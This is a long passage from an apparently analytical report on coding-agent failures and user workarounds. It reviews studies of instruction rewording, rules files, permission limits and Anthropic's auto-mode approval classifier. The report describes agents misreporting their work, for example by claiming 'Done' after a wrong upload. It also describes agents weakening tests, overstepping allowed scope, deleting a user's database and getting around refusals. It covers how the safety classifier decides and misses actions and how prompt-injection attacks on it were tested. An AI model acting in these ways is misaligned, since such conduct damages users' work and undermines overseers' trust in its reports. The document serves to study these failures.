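The two figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. With only 23 categories, a measured correlation near zero could reflect a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction. Each category's prevalence is estimated from at most 17 people, and noise in such estimates tends to push correlations towards zero. The scenarios may also have prompted some people to claim an experience that was only loosely similar. The number of posts about a failure needn't match the share of people who have ever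 encountered it, since a few people could encounter it every day. The results rule out a close match between what people mention and what they have experienced, but not a moderate one.

### Failures that people never notice

Users may have worked around failures they later forgot, but they can't have worked around failures they never noticed. Across the 23 categories, failures that participants rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included agents getting around security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and misreporting what they had done. If these ratings are accurate, users are least likely to develop workarounds for the failures they most need protection from.

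Nearly half of the ratings were guesses, though, by people who had not experienced the failure, and these people tended to rate failures as both more serious and harder to notice. Categories that few people had experienced would therefore tend to score as more serious and less noticeable, which could explain some of the correlation. The remaining ratings came from people who had noticed the failure at least once, but they couldn't report how many others they had missed.

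Checking agents' reports against the record of their work avoids relying on users' impressions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports by agents from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They compared each claim with the earlier conversation and the logged commands and results. They found at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support in 37.24% of the reports, and most of those reports contained more than one such claim.

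Yang and colleagues also examined cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. In 69.3% of the claims they classified, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request (the proposal the user wanted to update) had not changed. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts. A user who hadn't looked at the pull request would have had no reason to object, and the session would have looked like a success.

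The 37.24% does not measure the share of failures that users miss, because some of those users may have challenged the claim later and some of the claims may have been true but unsupported. Researchers could better estimate that share by counting how many of the 162 affected reports the developer questioned. That count would still leave out developers who noticed the problem and fixed it themselves without saying so.

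Other research suggests that failures can stay hidden in several ways. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that always submit a plausible-looking but wrong fix, and points out that someone who monitors only whether the agent finishes sees a perfect record. Running the agent again would make matters worse, because five matching answers look reassuring. In tests of file-management tasks, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases, and that checks on the final result did not detect these changes. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

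A user may also notice a failure too late to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how more autonomous agents may return control only after they have started or finished a consequential action. The user can still work differently next time, but that workaround shows how she responds to damage and may reveal little about what she would have done with an earlier warning.

Passi and Singh's report for Data & Society (2026) lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of the system's abilities and limits, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. Users also need most of these to devise a good workaround. A novice who can't read code, can't see what changed and doesn't know the settings may face the most gaps and leave the least evidence of them. A team that ranked gaps by the number of workarounds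 would therefore favour its most skilled users.

### Diagnosing the failing test

The developer with the failing test finds that the agent has rewritten two other files, so she adds "change only this file" to her next request. Any of the five kinds of gap could be the reason. For each kind, the table gives a possible explanation and an observation that would support it.

| Gap | What happened before she added the sentence | What would support this diagnosis |
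|---|---|---|
| Open request | Nothing she had written covered other files | With the sentence, repeated runs leave other files alone much more often |
| Ignored instruction | The project's rules file already told the agent to edit only the file she named | The rule was in the text the model was working from when it made the edits |
| Default over preference | She had asked for the smallest possible fix, and the agent added safety checks elsewhere | The agent adds similar checks in unrelated tasks when nobody asks for them |
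| Missing control | She looked for a way to close off the other files and settled for a sentence | The product has no such setting, and she uses one when a prototype offers it |
| Hidden outcome | The agent's closing message mentioned only the passing test | A list of changed files taken from the disk includes files missing from the message |

Before looking for any of these, she should find out whether the two extra edits were necessary. She could copy, on a small scale, the method Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took successful fixes by 18 models, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests, counting a block as needed if a test failed without it. If undoing the edits to either of her other files makes the test fail again, the correct fix needed more than one file. Her new sentence would then forbid that fix, and the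 agent's mistake, if it made one, was not explaining why it had to edit other files.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Goel and colleagues found that on average 11% of the code blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own fixes. Tests don't cover everything that people want from a program, so an edit that the tests don't require may still be useful. The method can show that an edit was necessary, but the developer has to judge whether an edit was unwanted.

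If the edits were unnecessary and unwanted, the next step is to check whether any instruction in the rules file against them was still in the model's working text, since only then did the model ignore it. If the software had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session, as reportedly happened with Summer Yue's inbox, repeating it may help for a while, but exempting such rules from summarization or enforcing them outside the model would be a more lasting fix.

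The developer can run an experiment to tell whether the agent ignored her instruction or a default overrode it. She could remove her request for the smallest fix and run the task again from the same starting files. If the agent adds the same safety checks, they are probably a default. She could then restore the request and add an instruction that conflicts with no default, such as a particular name for a new function. If the agent still adds safety checks, the problem is with that default if it uses the right name, and with following instructions more generally if it doesn't.

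The developer can test whether the original request was open by running the task with and without the added sentence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 76 test scenarios, with pairs of prompts that differed only in a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, went out of bounds in 15.8% of scenarios without the passage and 3.9% with it. A similar drop in the developer's case would suggest that the original request had left the boundary open.

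She is unlikely to see such a drop in ordinary use. If her agent went out of bounds in 15.8% of runs and her sentence had no effect, it would still stay in bounds for five runs in a row 42% of the time. She would need 18 such runs in a row to bring that probability below 5%. After a good week, she may reasonably feel that the sentence has worked, and this can start the false sense of safety in the third reading. The company that makes the agent can run the comparison hundreds of times.

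A drop also doesn't rule out a missing control, because a sentence can substitute fairly well for one. Comparing products can help show whether a control is missing. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that the same Sonnet model went out of bounds in 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. The scenarios were designed to tempt agents into overstepping, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. But since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. The cause could be the tools, the built-in instructions or the pauses for approval, and finding out which would require changing one of them at a time.

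The hidden outcome is the easiest to check. The developer or the product can compare the closing message with the list of changed files. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on agents that keep editing already correct code, proposes a similar comparison of the transcript with the changes to catch agents that edit after indicating that they should stop. If the message left out the two files, someone should also ask the developer whether she would have accepted the edits if she had known about them. If so, she mainly needed an honest report, and her sentence restricts the agent more than she wants.

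These checks work better than reading the log and guessing. In a study by Tang and colleagues, two experts labelled the same 100 episodes and agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable, since several gaps can occur together. In the original story, the developer never mentioned the other files, and the agent never told her that it had rewritten them. Her sentence deals only with the request. If the company responds with a setting that limits the agent to one file, she will no longer find unexpected edits in the other two, but the agent's closing message can still leave out changes it made to the permitted file.

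## Whether rewording instructions changes what agents do

Many people try rewording their instructions first, probably because it takes a few seconds and every agent accepts text. The effect depends on what the new words add. If a developer hadn't mentioned the other files, adding "change only this file" gives the model information it lacked. If the rules file already contained that limit, she is repeating it, perhaps in capitals. She might also promise the agent credit or threaten to replace it, which adds no information about the task. Experiments strongly support adding information, but they give mixed support to emphasis and very little to threats and flattery.

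### Broken rules and misread requests

Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions gives a rough idea of how many complaints better information could have prevented. They combined 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, with 5,785 from the SWE-chat collection. They used GPT-5.4 to analyze each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may not make sense without an instruction in the third. For each episode, they required the model to quote the messages that showed the developer's objection.

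In the first pass, the model produced many false alarms. It flagged behaviour the developers hadn't minded, and steps that seemed to have been skipped but might only have been missing from the log. The researchers had it check every record again, which cut the candidates from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% of them. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

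Tang and colleagues found that agents violated a developer's constraint in 38.33% of episodes. They attributed 73.68% of those violations, or about 28% of all episodes, to a failure to follow instructions. In one such case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes, and 44.10% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, traced to an underspecified request.

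More detail can prevent a misreading by ruling out some interpretations. One developer, who wanted a whole presentation in landscape, asked why a slide was in that format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format. Adding "Just explain, don't edit" would probably have prevented that. Repeating a rule that an agent has broken gives the model no information it hadn't already received, though it may help if a long session had buried or dropped the rule.

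This argument depends on the study's cause labels, which were less accurate (72%) than its labels for what went wrong (84%). The study's definition of a violation requires an explicit constraint, but one of its examples fits that definition poorly. An agent changed a login system and destroyed user data, then made another change that would have destroyed it again. According to the written description, the agent should have inferred the constraint from the first loss. Some of the "violations" therefore came from requests that left the constraint unstated, and clearer wording might have prevented them.

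The likely benefit of adding detail also varies by product. Violations made up 49.49% of episodes with command-line agents and 32.26% with agents in code editors, while underspecified requests caused 11.15% and 17.65%, respectively. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the interface may not explain these differences. Even so, users have less reason to blame their own instructions when a command-line agent misbehaves than when an editor agent does.

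### Adding missing information

The largest effects come from experiments that give agents complete requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. In two conditions, the agent received an incomplete request for new software and either had to start work at once or could first question a simulated client. In the third, it received the complete requirements. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

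| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions closed 62.3% of the gap between the incomplete and complete requests for GPT-5.6 Luna and 51.5% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Of the nine models tested with questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks.

The design makes questions look especially valuable. The tests depended on details such as how to start the program and what format its output should take, so an agent that couldn't ask was likely to fail however well it programmed. The simulated client had every requirement, and a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see it. Still, Li and colleagues found that in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, 69.2% of the requirements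 first stated after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so early questions could plausibly bring out many of them.

The agents in this experiment had instructions to ask about anything critical. A user can give the same instruction, and "ask me what is unclear before you start" may be the most useful rewording for someone who doesn't know what she has left out. Answering the questions takes time, and she has to be there to do it, or the agent may stall as some did in AM-Bench.

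An agent can understand a requirement and still fail to meet it. Li and colleagues also quizzed each model on 512 individual requirements. For 6.1% to 7.8% of them, depending on the model, it explained the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the matching test. Explaining the requirements further is unlikely to fix those failures.

Users who respond by specifying everything write many instructions that the model doesn't need. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, then varied which ones the prompt mentioned. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. Yet even without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts. In 41.1% of cases overall,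 they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did this far more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about bad weather. Detail is therefore most valuable for exceptions that a model can't guess.

Unnecessary instructions can make models follow a prompt less reliably. In one study, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. An automated search for the requirements worth stating improved Llama's results by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. These models are old, and current ones may handle longer lists. Some redundant instructions may still be worth keeping, because when a company updated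 its model, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to be met over 20% less often.

A short addition to the instructions can have a large effect if it addresses the right problem. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex worked in projects with an out-of-date instruction file. The agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that agreed with the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The initial share was apparently low because the agents were obeying incorrect instructions.

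### Repeating and stressing a rule

Capital letters affect how models process text. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) found that models scored up to 93% at singling out a target word when only that word was in capitals, though one variant reached only 35%. Changing the case of the whole sentence gave scores of 11% to 13%. This suggests that if people write every rule in capitals, none will stand out. The experiment also measured only whether a model picked out a word, and a model can register a rule and still break it. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database despite his instructions in capitals.

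Rephrasing a rule can matter more than stressing it, but the effects are hard to predict. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared differently worded instructions that asked for the same exact count. One version that used "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive instruction, while another "avoid" version did about as well as the positive one. Among positive instructions, a longer version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target to the end lowered it by 18.2. The common advice to tell a model what to do, and never what not to do, is therefore too simple. A user who rewrites an ignored rule might find a better wording, but she could just as easily replace a good wording with a worse one.

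An instruction's content may matter more than its wording. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on open-source projects' rules for work done with AI. Every agent complied when told to run a check or disclose AI help, since both add a step to work already done. Agents complied poorly with rules that called for restraint. The paper's explanation is that restraint conflicts with finishing the task, which is what agents are built to do, and that stronger models are only better at finishing.

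An instruction like "Change only this file" usually requires only mild restraint. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, stating what the agent was allowed to do sharply reduced boundary violations, so such instructions can work. They should work best when the agent can finish the job inside the boundary. If the fix needs a second file, the developer would want the agent to stop and tell her, but the findings on restraint suggest that the instruction is least reliable in that case.

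### Rules files

People who tire of repeating an instruction put it in a rules file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 projects and found that 98.2% of those with instructions for agents included at least one rule. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass, probably because agents had done so.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether rules files help agents solve programming problems. They took 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four models attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a model-generated file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. A further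 300 tasks from popular projects, for which only generated files existed, showed practically no change.

The developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2. The paper says these files raised costs by at most 19%, which matches the average across the four models but not the figures for GPT-5.2. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex agents that found savings in time and computation, but that study did not control for how the file's contents reached the model.

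Agents spent more because they followed the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests and read more of the project. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Many files include an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project doesn't document elsewhere.

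Rules files may still change how agents work even though the success rate stayed flat. The tests measured whether the fix worked, while many rules concern how the agent should make it. AM-Bench showed that agents can keep completing tasks at the same rate even when their compliance collapses. A developer who wants only one file changed could therefore benefit from a rule that has no effect on the success rate.

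Compliance in real projects looks lower than the use of uv suggests. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) turned written rules into automatic checks and applied them to 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 public projects. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 rules that could be evaluated. Most of that average came from rules that agents always followed and rules that they never followed, so it may be a poor guide to how likely agents are to follow a particular rule on a given day. This pattern could partly reflect rules that few changes tested, because a rule with one relevant change can only score 0% or 100%. The changes alone also can't show whether agents followed a rule because it was in the file or would have done the same without it.

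Reorganising the configuration file is unlikely to make agents follow a rule they ignore. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that varying the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In an exploratory analysis, compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions in a session, so starting a new session may help more than changing the file's headings. A rule's location also matters, because rewording it can't help if the agent never opens the file. In the study of contribution rules, agents opened the project's separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

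Agents also follow rules more often when software enforces them than when the rules are only in a prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, which converts AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the prompt alone.

### Threats, flattery and politeness

Some users try to motivate the agent. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) describes a public collection of prompts that threaten agents with replacement by a better model if they fail. The collection has more than 13,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. In the paper's debugging experiment, an agent with a trusting prompt found fewer surface-level faults but 59% more hidden ones. This is evidence against threats, though it also suggests that tone sometimes affects what agents do.

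A much larger experiment, *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from persuasion. It tested seven tactics adapted from research on how people influence each other at work, including flattery, appeals to friendship, offers of credit and threats. Each was placed before coding problems and compared with a neutral request. Five open-weight models produced about 180,000 answers. On 1,055 short programming puzzles, threats of "very negative consequences" made correct answers slightly less common and security warnings more common. Flattery and promises of credit did not significantly improve correctness. On 485 repairs to real software, which are closer to an agent's work, no tactic significantly affected correctness, and the choice of model mattered far more.

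The models in that experiment answered in one attempt rather than working as agents, and the researchers left out commercial models such as Claude. Results on the real repairs varied considerably between repeated runs, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, though users who threaten their agents are presumably hoping for a larger one.

Studies of politeness in prompts have had conflicting results. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) found that rude prompts could make answers worse and that moderate politeness was usually best, though the effect varied by language and model. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts produced better answers to multiple-choice questions.

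Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, show how such conflicts can arise. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each, beginning either with "Please answer the following question" or with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other wording. Across all the questions, these differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o mini did better with "please" on one of three measures, but GPT-4o leaned the other way. Someone who tested only a few questions could have found a large effect in either direction.

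These models are now old, but the method would work on any model. One wording that mattered was an instruction on how to format the answer. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly every time fell by 8.6 percentage points. Unlike "please", this instruction specifies part of what the user wants.

Irrelevant text can also improve results. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), an automated search found unrelated passages that raised a particular model's accuracy, sometimes by more than purpose-built methods did. So a strange phrase that a user trusts could work. But the search scored many candidates on many examples, which users rarely do.

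### How useless wording gets a good reputation

The same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. For 17.7% of the questions in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o answered correctly in most of the 100 runs but not all, even at the setting meant to minimise variation. Agents take many steps, and their runs can diverge at each one.

Suppose that an agent completes a certain kind of task half the time and that a new phrase makes no difference. The developer's first attempt fails, so she adds the phrase and tries again. The phrase will appear to work 50% of the time. If it doesn't, she tries another, and the chance that at least one of three useless phrases appears to work is

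1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%.

She then stops because the task is done. She never reruns the successful wording to see whether it fails, or retries the original.

One success after rewording an instruction is very weak evidence that the new phrase helped. If a good phrase raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a success is only 1.2 times as likely with a good phrase as with a useless one. A user who first thought there was a 50% chance that the phrase was good should now think there is about a 55% chance.

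Sharing tips makes the problem worse. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase on three tasks, about 125 will see it succeed every time and can honestly recommend it. Another 125 will see it fail every time, but few people post about a phrase that did nothing.

Before agents became common, people usually wrote prompts by trial and error. Yang, Shi and colleagues, citing *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) and other work, describe how developers start with a short prompt, notice something wrong and add an instruction. They point out that this process reveals only a small part of what the model might do. It also has no step for removing instructions.

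Testing a phrase properly is expensive for one developer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, she would need about 90 runs with each wording. At the $1.15 per task that Gloaguen and colleagues recorded for Sonnet 4.5, those runs would cost about $200, far too much to spend on one failing test. She can get weaker evidence at almost no extra cost by adding "change only this file" to a random half of her ordinary requests and counting how often the agent edits other files with and without the phrase. She can test an old rule the same way, by switching it off in her rules file for a random half of her sessions. If the agent behaves no differently after a few months, she can probably delete the rule.

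## Whether permission limits and approval prompts stop harmful actions

When rewording fails, a user can restrict the agent instead. "Restrict" can mean setting limits that software enforces, having the agent ask before it acts, or writing down what it must not do. These protect against different failures, and a user who confuses them can get much less protection than she expects.

### Three kinds of limit

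Software outside the model can enforce limits on an agent, such as read-only access to a database, a deny rule that blocks a tool, or a sandbox that confines the agent's commands to certain files and network addresses. A permission prompt leaves the decision to a person. A written limit, such as "change only this file", is weaker. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions in a prompt or rules file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

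| Limit | What it can stop | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by software | Any action it covers, even if the model ignores its instructions and nobody is watching | Harmful actions inside the permitted area | Setting it up, and changing it when a task needs more access |
| Prompt that a person answers | Any action that triggers a prompt, including one that nobody thought to forbid | Whatever the person approves without understanding it | The user's attention, and the time the agent spends waiting |
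| Stated only in words | Actions that the model recognises as covered and avoids | Actions that the model takes anyway | A few seconds of writing |

Enforced limits vary in strength. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool, so the model never sees it. A deny rule for a particular command only checks the command's text, and the documentation warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a firmer limit, the documentation recommends the sandbox, which uses the operating system to isolate files and network access, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. Guidance from the University of Vermont says that a control on one route to a file doesn't automatically cover the others. Even an enforced limit can therefore give a user a false sense of safety if it covers less than she thinks.

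The sandbox is also the option that takes the most work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. Another refused several requests and felt that the agent then found a way around the refusals. When a user refuses an action, the agent can't tell from the refusal alone whether the user objects to that action or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues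 want products to let users specify which they mean.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but the two rates don't establish it. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. A plan also covers many actions at once. Suppose that a user objects to 3% of actions, independently of one another, and rejects any plan containing at least one that she objects to. The share of 16-step plans that she rejects is

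1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

The same level of care could therefore produce both figures. People also reject plans because they prefer a different design, not only because they see a danger. To test whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert one that no attentive reader should approve.

### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%).

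Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a language model acts as a classifier and decides in the user's place whether an action may run. According to Anthropic's engineers, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

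Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had required both auto mode and a person's approval for every command, they would have stopped 943 of these commands, only six more than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have run. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. A person who has to approve every command is evidently a poor backup for the classifier. The table doesn't show how well people would do if the software asked them about only a few suspicious commands.

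### How much of the failure is fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to permission prompts as they repeat. Both Perplexity and Anthropic call it a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Some of this drop may be due to differences in who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But the drop is consistent with the evidence on repeated browser warnings.

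Fatigue explains only a small part of the result, though. Even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so without fatigue they would still have caught only roughly one in six, far fewer than auto mode. Many may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have understood what the commands would do. Fewer prompts would not help someone who can't interpret the command.

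*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe, because attention is limited and a malicious request can hide among hundreds of routine ones. The experiment's numbers give a rough idea of when this happens. Suppose that asking about everything leaves the user catching 5% of dangerous actions, while asking rarely keeps her at 17%, but only for the actions that a filter selects. The rest run unchecked. Asking rarely is then safer if

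share of dangerous actions that the filter selects × 17% > 5%.

The filter would have to select more than about 29% of the dangerous actions, which is a modest requirement. Both policies would still let most of the dangerous actions through, so choosing between them matters less than having some other protection.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic commissioned the experiment and published it to support making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose customer database is at stake. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a weak estimate of what developers catch in their own projects, although with a gap of 75 percentage points, only a large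 error would reverse the ranking.

The experiment also scored only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have caught all of them. A checker's value also depends on how often it blocks harmless work. In tests Anthropic reported earlier, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is small, but it consists of mistakes agents actually made, whereas the experiment's planted commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

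In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not mentioned overwriting the project's history. The engineers wrote that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

A separate comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience, in the work they gave the agent or in how much access it had.

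The figures also don't include how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4), the share of all sessions that were both flagged and harmful would have been higher in auto mode. Nothing suggests this happened, but the figures don't rule it out.

Outside firms also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. One, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection.

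In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but notes that 11% of the planted commands still got through. He would like more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents where they can't reach anything whose loss or exposure would do harm.

### How users loosen their own limits

Approval prompts protect only the people who leave them on. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a language interpreter such as Python to run any program, which gives the agent nearly the same access. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all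 command-line users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

These settings are workarounds for a safeguard, like the barcodes that nurses stuck to doorjambs. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". The use of these settings supports the view that workarounds reveal missing controls, since many users evidently wanted an option between answering every approval prompt and answering none.

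Some allow-rules are sensible, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests. A rule that lets the agent run an interpreter is riskier because it also covers programs that haven't been written yet.

An approval given in a hurry can also stay in effect longer than the user intends. According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions in that project. An approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. Salerno and colleagues warn that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a product that learns from past approvals could infer a preference they don't have.

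Auto mode addresses part of this by suspending the broadest allow-rules while it is on. For someone who had been bypassing all checks, almost any classifier is an improvement. Since October 2026 Anthropic has been extending auto mode to more of its apps, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has made a similar change. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The classifier therefore interrupts people less, but these figures don't measure how much harm it prevents.

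### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem isn't general carelessness. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed coding-agent users in August and September 2026, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for finding research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots, and responses that failed attention checks or arrived implausibly fast.

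In the survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

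A reviewer can come back to code later, but when she answers a permission prompt she has to predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do. The command may expose a password without changing any code. Respondents who inspected lists of changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven types without reading them, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that such lists give people something concrete to check.

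Respondents who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely before approving them. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may take more interest in news about them, and some may watch the agent's output instead of reading its requests, so the gap does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

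Respondents who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions unread. People working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving six of the seven types of action unread more often than other respondents. If these answers are accurate, people check prompts less carefully in the work where a mistake could do the most harm.

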